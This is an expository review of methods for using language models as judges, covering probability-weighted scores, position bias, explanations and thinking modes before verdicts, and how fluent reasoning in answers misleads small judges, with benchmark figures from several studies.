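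The judges don't use most of a long scale. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers from 1 to 99 after an explanation, each multiple of five averaged a probability of 0.036, and each number next to a multiple of five averaged 0.002. The printed scores cluster on the same few round numbers. The weighted score was equally accurate on both scales for Llama-3.1-8B, at 79.3%, and slightly less accurate on the long one for GPT-4o.

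A user who needs whole numbers can round the weighted score. With rounding, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 75.0% on the 9-point scale and 78.5% on the 99-point scale, where only 7% of pairs tied. A long scale therefore helps when the score no longer depends on a single token.

A small shift in probability can also change the most likely score more than the weighted score. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.31 to a score of 80 and 0.30 to a score of 60. Moving 0.02 from the first to the second changes the most likely score by 20 points and the weighted score by 0.4. Wang and colleagues used an index from 0 to 1 to measure how often a pair's result changed between the two scales. For Llama-3.1-8B without an explanation, the index on RewardBench was 0.20 with the most likely score and 0.04 with the weighted score. For GPT-4o, it was 0.15 and 0.08.

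A risk-averse version of this method lowers an answer's score if much of its probability lies below the mean. An answer that is certain to score 4 and one that is equally likely to score 3 or 5 both average 4, but the second drops to about 3.3 after the deduction. The plain average captures nearly all of the benefit. The deduction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 79.9% and lowered it on MT-Bench from 81.5% to 81.4%.

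### Averaging before the verdict

Token probabilities can also be used in pairwise ranking, where the judge prints a choice instead of a number. Suppose the judge sees two answers in both orders, and the probability it gives to answer 1 being better is 0.9 in the first order and 0.4 in the second. The judge prints answer 1 once and answer 2 once, so the pair counts as a tie. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.65, so answer 1 wins.

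When the printed verdicts agree, averaging before or after them gives the same accuracy. Any gain must therefore come from pairs where the verdict flips, which happens often with small judges. Wang and colleagues tested this with a three-option verdict (first better, tie, second better) and a short explanation. Averaging before the verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 88.4% on RewardBench and from 86.1% to 86.5% on MT-Bench.

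The probability from each prompt still includes position bias. In the example, the two probabilities could come from an underlying preference of 0.65 for answer 1 plus a bias of 0.25 towards whichever answer comes first. The probability for answer 1 would then be 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, and averaging the two would cancel the bias. Running only one order would leave the full bias in the score. In the three-option test, the average gap between the judgments in the two orders was about eight times as large for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-4o.

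Averaging over both orders cancels position bias only if the bias is about equally strong in each order and doesn't overwhelm the judge's preference. If a judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.99 in first place and 0.02 in second place, the average is 0.505. That is only half a percentage point above an even split, so a small change in wording could reverse the result.

Averaging first also makes small judges' preferences more transitive. When judges gave a two-option verdict and an explanation, the share of MT-Bench triples with intransitive preferences fell from 23.4% to 4.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6% to 0.7% for GPT-4o.

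Finer-grained verdicts don't help in this format. With averaged probabilities and an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench when it chose between two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. The extra options distinguish "slightly better" from "much better". GPT-4o stayed between 88.6% and 88.9%.

### Pairs that mislead the judge

Averaging recovers the judge's preference even when that preference is wrong. On the hard chat section of RewardBench, where the worse answer often looks better, the weighted score was less accurate than the most likely score in 13 of 24 combinations, 12 of which involved a 7B or 8B judge.

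The largest loss was in pairwise ranking with Mistral-7B, which fell from 51.0% to 39.3% with an explanation. Its printed verdicts had flipped so often that it averaged about half a point per pair, as random guessing would. Averaging the probabilities removed the position bias from the result and revealed a preference for the polished but wrong answer. Pointwise scoring was safer. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B went from 58.0% to 58.8%, Prometheus-2-7B from 50.8% to 54.4%, and Mistral-7B from 50.5% to 49.1%.

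A tie can be useful information when a project can send doubtful pairs to a person. If the judge's preference flips when the pair's order is swapped, that is a reason to send it, and averaging the two results would hide the flip.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies both forms of averaging to reduce two kinds of inconsistency in judges. In the first, a judge's scores conflict with its comparisons, as when it gives answer A a higher score than B but picks B when comparing the two directly. In the second, its comparisons are intransitive. This includes cases with ties, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C.

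They attribute the first kind mainly to information lost in the printed score. They prove that two distributions can have the same most likely score but different means, as in the worked example of 4.4 and 3.6. For the second kind, they found that most violations involve ties, which they break using token probabilities.

The new method prompts the judge for a score out of 100, then converts the weighted score back to the original 5-point scale. For comparisons, it adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders of the answers and takes the outcome with the largest total. The baseline uses a printed score from 1 to 5 and counts a comparison as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. The questions came from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, and people had checked the labels. Each table cell gives the baseline's result, then the new method's,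 in percent.

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Groups of four answers with a contradiction | Comparisons that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 32.4 → 8.1 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 20.3 → 3.8 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 7.2 → 1.9 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 11.7 → 2.8 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

With the new method, the 8B judge matched the labels as often as the 70B judge did, after trailing it by almost five points under the baseline. It also contradicted itself less often across its comparisons than the 70B judge had under the baseline. Conflicts between scores and comparisons, however, fell most for the 70B judge.

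The scoring rules exaggerate some of these gains. A tie counts as wrong whenever the label has a winner, so the baseline gets no credit when it flips. Judges that flip often, as small ones do, therefore have the most to gain. Similarly, two equal scores count as a conflict if the comparison has a winner, and a 5-point scale produces many equal scores.

The scores themselves improved less clearly. On the 5-point scale, the new method's score was closer to the reference than the printed score was in 56.8% of cases for the 8B judge but only 45.4% for the 3B judge, so the 3B judge's scores got worse. Simple G-Eval-style weighting had already reduced the 8B judge's conflicts from 29.7% to 25.3%, so the longer scale and the rescaling account for only the last 1.6 points of the reduction.

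*TrustJudge* also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thinking model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 58.8% of cases, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging with the new method lowered this to 49.3%, so a poor judge can remain unreliable even when averaging makes it more consistent.

The rescaling formula, as printed, could cause problems for anyone reproducing the method. It applies the exponential function to the probabilities, exp(p_k) / Σ_j exp(p_j), which makes them more equal. On a 5-point scale, this would change the scores in the worked example from 4.4 and 3.6 to 3.29 and 3.13. The formula may be a notation error, since the surrounding text refers to logits, the raw numbers z from which the probabilities are calculated. Dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities avoids the problem.

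### No single best score range

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The judges scored summaries, dialogue, reasoning, general answers and translations on five scales, with top scores of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100. Each scale was the best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

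The best scale can differ between tasks even for a single judge. Gemma-2-9B's correlation with human scores for helpfulness was 0.41 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 0.38 on a scale of 1 to 10, but for translation quality it was 0.14 and 0.18. Using a separate set of labelled examples to choose the scale and the way of reading the score gave an average correlation of 0.187 over 24 combinations. Always using weighted scores from 1 to 10 did almost as well, at 0.181, while weighted scores from 1 to 5 gave 0.149. The best choice in hindsight would have reached 0.257.

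The comparison between printed and weighted scores gave more stable results. Weighted scores, which Liu and colleagues call soft scores, correlated better with human scores than printed scores did in most of the usable runs. These runs used newer judges and other tasks, and they support the earlier results. They included no large judge, however, so they can't show by themselves that the results transfer across judge sizes.

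Averaging also loses information. On a scale of 1 to 3, a judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 3 gets the same weighted score, 2, as a judge that puts all its probability on 2. JudgeMoE keeps the whole distribution from each of its six judges and combines them with a weighted geometric mean, using weights that a small trained network chooses for each example. On the original ten tests, its average correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge on each test, but the difference could be due to chance. With six more tests, the average gain was 0.039 and was unlikely to be due to chance.

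The average correlation was 0.263 when the network received only the six printed scores, 0.310 when it received only the six weighted scores, and 0.367 when it received both. The last result suggests that the mean and the mode each contain information the other lacks. These figures describe a trained combination of judges, so they don't show how much a single judge gains.

In a geometric mean, one judge that gives the right score almost no probability can outweigh the others. On translations scored from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B's scores correlated negatively with human scores. Combining all six judges equally gave a correlation of 0.002, compared with 0.141 for Gemma-2-9B alone. A combination of small judges also may not match a larger model. On four tests where Liu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-72B, it averaged 0.536, while JudgeMoE averaged 0.497.

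### Getting usable probabilities

A small open model running on a local machine exposes the probability of every token, while a hosted model may expose only some of them or none. This gives small judges an advantage unrelated to their ability to judge. OpenAI's interface gave Wang and colleagues the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o. That is enough for a 9-point scale, but on the 99-point scale without an explanation, the score tokens among those 20 held only about 0.9 of the probability on average. The missing probability may partly explain why the 99-point scale lowered GPT-4o's accuracy.

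The program must also find the token position where it should read the score. For the three small judges, Wang and colleagues began the reply themselves, with a phrase such as "Rating A:", and read the probabilities for the next token. If the judge wrote an explanation first and didn't follow a set format, they used the last position where score tokens held more than half of the probability. If no position met that condition, the answer got the minimum score of 1. An answer can therefore get a low score just because the judge's reply was badly formatted, so it helps to count how often this rule applies.

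Two-digit scores can also be misread. Llama-3.1 has a single token for each two-digit number, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 write numbers digit by digit, so on a scale of 1 to 10 their token "1" may be a score of 1 or the start of 10. Suppose one of these judges gives "9" and "1" a probability of 0.5 each and always follows the "1" with a "0". Its average score is 9.5, but a program that reads only the first token reports 5. The program must either multiply in the probability of the second digit or use a scale that ends at 9.

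The probabilities must come from the model at temperature 1. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, and as the temperature nears 0, the weighted score approaches the most likely score.

Even correctly read probabilities may be poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often people would give each score. For well-calibrated probabilities, Liu and colleagues give the standard result that the expected squared error is Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)², where Y is the human score and a is the single number we report. This error is smallest when a is the mean, while reporting the mode gives the best chance of matching the human score exactly. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, neither is guaranteed to be the best choice for its purpose.

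The spread of a judge's probabilities is a doubtful measure of how much people disagree. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues compared the spread with how much human raters disagreed about each pair. When the judges gave no explanation, the correlation in pointwise scoring was 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 for GPT-4o. In pairwise ranking, it was essentially zero for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.27 for GPT-4o. The weighted score can still rank answers well, because ranking needs only the order to be right. But a probability of 0.65 from an 8B judge isn't good evidence of a 65% chance that people would agree.

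A simple trained formula can also predict a score from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses the term "latent judges" for judges whose scores come from internal signals like these instead of the printed text. Predicting a score from activations requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, whereas a weighted score requires no training.

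### How the gains compare across sizes

In pointwise scoring without an explanation, weighting scores by their token probabilities raised the accuracy of the large judge, GPT-4o, and all three small judges on both of Wang and colleagues' test sets. On RewardBench, the small judges gained 7 to 9 points and GPT-4o gained 4, but the small judges had more errors to begin with. Weighting removed 25% of GPT-4o's errors and 25% to 27% of the small judges' errors, so the difference in initial errors is enough to explain the difference in points on this test.

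On MT-Bench, the small judges' errors fell by 23% to 34%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o, so they gained more even after allowing for their greater room to improve. The gap is much wider in pairwise ranking, where averaging before the three-option verdict removed 38% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on RewardBench and less than 3% of GPT-4o's. A judge whose verdict rarely changes when the answers are swapped has few errors that averaging can fix, so a large judge with strong position bias would probably gain as well.

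These comparisons used one large judge from 2024 and three small ones from about the same time. Even with weighted scores, the small judges were less accurate than the large one. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% on RewardBench with weighted scores, while GPT-4o reached 84.0% with its printed scores alone.

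## Reasoning before the verdict

The probability of each score depends on all the text before it, including anything the judge has already written. If the prompt asks for an explanation first, that explanation can therefore change the score. Researchers use the word "reasoning" for three kinds of text, including explanations written after the score, which can't affect it.

An ordinary model writes a short explanation if the prompt asks for one. Wang and colleagues, for example, told their judges to explain briefly and then state the verdict. A thinking model produces a much longer trace, in which it may solve the question itself, check the result and revise its conclusion. Some thinking models, including the Qwen3 family, can run with the trace turned off, so researchers can compare the two modes of a single model.

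A judge can also give its score first and explain it afterwards. Language models write one token after another, so an explanation that follows the score can't change it. It may help a reader notice a mistake, but it is no record of how the judge reached the number. (Asking for the explanation might still shift the score a little, since the request is in the prompt.)

### The case for reasoning first

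A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A judge that must name a score immediately has only that much computation to find and weigh the errors in an answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can do a calculation line by line and refer back to the result. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues offered preliminary evidence that reasoning helps judges, and Chiang and Lee also studied its effect.

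The argument holds only if the judge's written reasoning is more accurate than its immediate verdicts. Suppose a judge's immediate verdicts on arithmetic answers are right 80% of the time, but the calculations it writes out are right only 70% of the time. If its verdict always follows its calculation, reasoning first lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The verdict must also follow from the reasoning, which isn't guaranteed. In most of the wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer and chose that answer anyway.

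### How one explanation narrows the scores

A judge could write many different explanations for the same answer, some favourable and some critical. Its overall probability for a score k is an average over all of them:

P(k) = Σ_r P(r) · P(k | r)

Here r ranges over the possible explanations, P(r) is the probability that the judge writes explanation r, and P(k | r) is the probability that it then gives score k. A program that generates one explanation and then reads the score probabilities obtains P(k | r) for only one r.

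Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of writing a favourable explanation of answer A, which leads to a weighted score of 7, and a 40% chance of writing a critical one, which leads to a weighted score of 4. The average is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. If answer B has the same two possible scores but a 90% chance of a favourable explanation, its average is 6.7. If the judge writes only its most likely explanation, both answers get a 7 and tie. Weighting the scores by their probabilities can't recover the difference, because those probabilities depend on the explanation already written and don't reflect how likely the judge was to write the other one.

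Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing as the average standard deviation of the score distribution, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.101 without an explanation and 0.060 with one, a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.5 on the original 1-to-9 scale. GPT-4o's fell further, from 0.103 to 0.039. The spread was smaller with an explanation for both judges, in all three formats and on both test sets.

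The next table shows how the explanation affected accuracy on RewardBench when the verdict came from the token probabilities. Each cell gives the percent accuracy without an explanation, then with one.

| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 → 87.4 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 → 72.7 | 76.8 → 72.1 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
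| Mistral-7B | 72.1 → 63.8 | 71.0 → 68.1 | 59.1 → 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 → 64.6 | 70.8 → 70.5 | 48.8 → 69.7 |

In pointwise scoring, explaining before scoring lowered the accuracy of the weighted score by 6.6 to 10.6 points for the small judges and by only 0.6 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the four judges, the drop was 6.5 points for the weighted score and 1.4 for the most likely score. This fits the narrowing account, because only the weighted score uses the spread that is lost when a judge explains first.

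Narrowing can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, since GPT-4o's distribution narrowed more than Llama-3.1-8B's and its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o probably loses little by ignoring other explanations because the one it writes is usually correct. The small judges' explanations may also have misled them directly. Even with the most likely score, all three were about 2 points more accurate in pointwise scoring when they wrote no explanation first. In mathematics and code, writing a few sentences about a solution evidently doesn't replace working through it. Llama-3.1-8B's largest loss with weighted scores was on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which covers both subjects, where an explanation lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%.

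In pairwise ranking, by contrast, small judges did better when they explained their reasoning first. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.6 points, Mistral-7B gained 4.8 and Prometheus-2-7B gained almost 21. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B rose from 33.4%, far worse than guessing, to 75.4%. The size of that change may reflect its training, which taught it to write feedback before a verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that, for a small judge, the benefit of reasoning about a comparison outweighs the loss of information. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B's 74.2% with an explanation is about 5 points below its result when it scored each answer separately without explaining.

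### Averaging over several explanations

If the trouble comes from committing to one explanation, a program can sample several, say ten, read the weighted score after each one, and average the scores. This average estimates the full sum over r. In the worked example, it would be close to 5.8 for answer A and 6.7 for answer B. With ten explanations per answer, the standard error of the difference is still about 0.55 points, so the judge would put the two answers in the wrong order about once in twenty attempts.

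Averaging over ten explanations of 100 tokens each requires generating 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with a single token for a score without an explanation. For a small judge doing pointwise scoring, averaging must also offset the accuracy lost by explaining first. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B would have to recover 6.6 points just to match scoring without explanations. Wang and colleagues generated each explanation by always taking the most likely token, so their results describe a judge that produces only one explanation per prompt.

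A simpler kind of repetition has produced modest gains. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, which took three times as much computation. Average accuracy over the four sections of RewardBench rose by 1.8 points for the 0.6B model, 0.5 for the 1.7B model and 0.9 for the 4B model. Averaging weighted scores over several explanations might do better, because combining verdicts discards the probabilities behind them. But repetition will not remove a judge's systematic bias toward the wrong answer.

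### Ten tokens or eight thousand

SLMJury, from June 2026, is the largest experiment on reasoning in judges of this size. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on solutions to problems from eight datasets. They class three of the datasets as mathematics, two as science and three as general reasoning, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story or working out what a pronoun refers to. The solutions came from two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. A program checked each verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the known one. Each judge made 64,824 judgments in each setting.

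The quick setting allowed ten tokens. The long setting allowed up to 8,192 and included an instruction to reason step by step. Thirteen judges ran in both settings. The other three always reason before answering and would have used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict.

The table breaks down the overall results for the three 7B and 8B judges by subject, giving the quick result and then the long one, in percent. Each subject's figures are unweighted averages over its datasets, whereas the overall figures give more weight to larger datasets.

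| Judge | Overall | Mathematics | Science | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8 → 83.7 | 94.1 → 92.0 | 86.1 → 84.8 | 83.4 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 → 86.6 | 95.9 → 94.4 | 60.4 → 85.4 | 58.7 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 87.4 | 95.6 → 93.6 | 87.9 → 88.0 | 86.4 → 86.4 |

Laddha and colleagues conclude that the effect of reasoning depends on the subject. Of the 13 judges, 8 did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and 8 did better on general reasoning with long ones. All three judges in the table fit this pattern on mathematics, where reasoning lowered their scores by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Only one fits it on general reasoning, with a gain of about 22 points, while another lost about 8 and the third did not change. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with reasoning on all eight datasets.

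Qwen2.5-7B's gain seems to come more from fixing a fault than from deliberation. Its quick verdicts on science and general questions were about 25 points behind the other two judges', and reasoning closed most of that gap.

### When the prompt contains the answer

All these prompts included the correct answer, and for the mathematics datasets the judge also received a worked solution where one existed. The quick prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer. If the reference and the student's solution both end in 408, the judge can output "correct" without doing any mathematics. Ten tokens are enough for this. A high score therefore shows that the judge can match answers, which is useful but much easier than recognising a wrong solution unaided. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference as a separate, harder task.

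Matching also explains how reasoning can do harm. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school mathematics problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% in the long setting. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's plausible steps and missed a mismatch that a direct comparison of answers would have shown. The difference may come from the instructions as much as from the number of tokens, since only the quick prompt told the judge to ignore those steps.

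One of the larger gains is harder to explain. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of resolving a pronoun in ten tokens, but the judge didn't need to resolve it because the prompt included the answer, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.6% in ten tokens. Perhaps the 4B model needed the extra tokens to work out which option the student had chosen.

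The Qwen3 models also decoded differently in the long setting. They chose the most likely token at each step for quick verdicts, but sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's loss of 1.5 points is far too large to be chance with this many judgments, but it can't be attributed to thinking alone.

A quick verdict saves a lot of computation, though less than the two token limits suggest. Laddha and colleagues put the reduction at nearly 800 times, which assumes that a long verdict uses its full allowance of 8,192 tokens and that reading the prompt takes almost no computation. A judge that stops after 400 tokens generates only 40 times as many as one that stops after ten, and both must read the same prompt.

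### Thinking models and open-ended scores

SLMJury also had the 16 judges score summaries and conversations from 1 to 5. Every judge was allowed 8,192 tokens for these tasks, so the results show how the models differ but not what happens when the same judge reasons less.

The closest comparison is between Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, two 14B models from Microsoft. They share a base model, but Phi-4-Reasoning had further training to think at length. On MT-Bench conversations, the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores was 0.215 for Phi-4 and 0.570 for Phi-4-Reasoning. On SummEval the order reversed, with 0.520 for Phi-4 and 0.479 for Phi-4-Reasoning.

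The SummEval scores came from people, while the MT-Bench reference scores came from two much larger language models. At least one of those, GPT-OSS-120B, is a reasoning model, so a judge that reasons may agree with it partly because the two share scoring tendencies. The MT-Bench test also had only 80 questions. Laddha and colleagues take the result as a sign that reasoning helps judges grade quality but hinders right-or-wrong verdicts. The human ratings don't support the first claim, at least for the two judge models.

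Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the thinking model, Qwen3-8B, scored highest on both tests. It reached 0.453 on SummEval and 0.466 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.324 and 0.216 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.293 and 0.050 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B is also the newest of the three and differs from the others in many ways besides its thinking mode, so these figures are a good reason to choose it but weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

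### Thinking without a reference answer

Jayarao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching thinking mode on and off in each of three Qwen3 models. They used RewardBench, where the judge sees two answers and no reference answer, and showed every pair in both orders. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with thinking off, then on.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
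| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The average gain was about 10 points for each of the three models. All are smaller than the 7B to 13B range, but the pattern is clear. Thinking helped greatly with mathematics and code and much less with safety. It also helped noticeably on hard chat for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. The 4B model scored 78.8%, close to the 79.4% that GPT-4o achieved with pairwise ranking in Wang and colleagues' test. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking, so a long reasoning trace can't make up for a judge's inability to understand the question.

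With thinking, the 4B model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, including reading the prompt. Putting seven example judgments in the prompt took about eight times as much and gained 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for thinking. Thinking also made the 4B model more consistent, with 91.3% of its verdicts on a sample of RewardBench pairs staying the same when the answers swapped places, up from 83.4%.

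In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to Qwen3-8B. They tested the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models with thinking on and off, using RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. Thinking again helped most in mathematics and coding. It improved accuracy little on safety and knowledge questions, and lowered it on some of them.

They then read individual cases to find out why. Thinking helped when the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step in a proof or the behaviour of a program. It made no difference when the better answer was obvious. It was harmful when the judge considered more factors and based its verdict on an irrelevant one. On factual questions, the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without thinking, which makes sense because thinking longer doesn't give a model facts it lacks, such as a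 date.

The extra compute needed for thinking also varied with the task. With thinking, Qwen3-4B used 11.2 times as many tokens as it did without thinking on a set of general instructions, and 3.4 times as many on a set of safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small network that uses a numerical summary of the question and both answers to decide whether the judge should think. Training maximises the expected number of correct verdicts while keeping average compute within a limit C, where a verdict without thinking counts as 1. Because future questions may differ from the training data, the method gives extra weight to examples that the router gets wrong and to those that need a lot of compute.

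On questions like those in its training data, the router was at least as accurate as thinking every time, with about half the compute. With a budget of 4, the 8B judge averaged 90.0% on the three test sets, using 3.9 times the compute of ordinary verdicts. The best competing router got 88.9% with 3.4 times the compute. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing when to think, and less from how this router chooses.

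### Explanations and consistent verdicts

An explanation may also make a judge's verdicts more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. Their main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they differed only slightly.

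The judges normally produced an explanation before each verdict. Even with this reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave contradictory verdicts on 22% of the easy pairs and 57% of the hard ones. When Feng and colleagues prompted the judges for the verdict alone, most models became less consistent on both easy and hard pairs. On the hard pairs, the effect depended on the judge's strength. Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, held steady or improved slightly.

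Qwen3-30B, the paper's example of a weaker judge, has more than twice as many parameters as the largest of the small judges, although it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its result can suggest what to expect from a 7B model but can't establish it. GPT-OSS-120B, which already reasons before answering, also became more consistent as Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from low to high, although they call the benefit of deeper reasoning minor.

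Feng and colleagues compared 13 judges and found that the less consistent ones also made more errors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 on RewardBench 2. That correlation is across different models, so a prompt that makes one model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate by a similar amount. A judge that writes the same bad argument in both orders would become more consistent but no more accurate.

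### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear when we hold the model fixed and look at what else changed. For Llama-3.1-8B in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a short explanation lowered the accuracy of the weighted scores by 6.6 points in pointwise scoring but raised it by 5.6 points in pairwise ranking, on the same RewardBench pairs. Feng and colleagues found that explanations help in pairwise comparisons, which agrees with the pairwise result but is not evidence about the pointwise one.

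The effect of an explanation also depends on how a program reads the score. If the program takes only the most likely score, an explanation lowers Llama-3.1-8B's performance in pointwise scoring by 2.6 points instead of 6.6, and GPT-4o gains 1.1 points. Someone who uses a large judge through a text interface could therefore correctly find that explanations help, while someone who reads a small judge's token probabilities could correctly find that they hurt.

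The reference answer explains the conflicting results on mathematics. When the prompt included the correct answer, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on SLMJury's three mathematics datasets fell from 96.6% to 94.1% with thinking turned on. Without a reference answer, turning on thinking raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs from 77.1% to 96.1%. The judge assesses a single solution in SLMJury and chooses between two in RewardBench, but such a large difference is hard to explain by format alone. When the prompt supplies the answer, the judge doesn't need to solve the problem, and thinking can lead it to reject a solution that matches.

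The kind of model is the hardest factor to isolate. A short explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise accuracy on hard chat from 44.1% to 50.0%, while thinking raised Qwen3-4B's from 60.1% to 78.8% on the same section. Part of that difference must come from the models themselves, because Qwen3-4B is newer and was well ahead even without thinking. Training for long reasoning also isn't enough to make a good judge. In *TrustJudge*, the 8B thinking model's scores conflicted with its own comparisons about twice as often as Llama-3.1-8B's did.

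The best-supported choice for an ordinary model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is to score each answer separately, without an explanation, and read the token probabilities. If the judge has to name the better of two answers, it should write an explanation before giving its verdict. Thinking mode is worth the extra computation on mathematics and code when no trusted answer is available. The evidence for this benefit is strongest for 4B models, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it extends to 8B.

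### Reasoning inside the answer

Many models now show their reasoning along with their answers, so a judge may have to read reasoning it didn't write. This carries a different risk from asking the judge to think. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges with no reference answer decide whether an answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the full reasoning behind it.

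Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and got 23.2% right. Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers against the known ones. The table gives the results in percent, first with the answer alone and then with the reasoning added.

| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 50 → 86 |
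| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6 → 28.4 | 77 → 92 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 30 → 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 45 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 29 → 8 |

Even before they saw the reasoning, both 8B judges were right less often than a judge that rejected every answer, which would have been right 76.8% of the time. Once they saw it, they accepted nearly every answer. Qwen3-8B was judging its own work, but Llama-3.1-8B moved in the same direction, so a preference for its own writing can't be the only cause. The two strongest judges used the reasoning to find mistakes that they had missed when they saw only the answer.

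One example shows how a small judge goes wrong on the question of who the girl is in Green Day's video for "21 Guns". The reasoning starts by assigning the song to the wrong album, then builds a coherent story around a person called Amanda Kessel and repeats her name in increasingly confident wording. Each step is consistent with the one before it, so a judge that doesn't know the correct answer has little basis for rejecting the reasoning.

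With the reasoning in view, Qwen3-8B accepted 87% of the wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, up from 40% without it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94.0% of the answers were correct and it accepted 99% of those. Tu and colleagues found that weak judges also became much too ready to accept answers on harder mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

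Inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which broke its flow without adding errors, made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false statements had a stronger effect. The judges therefore respond both to whether the reasoning is true and to how smoothly it reads, and any current model can write smooth reasoning for a wrong answer.

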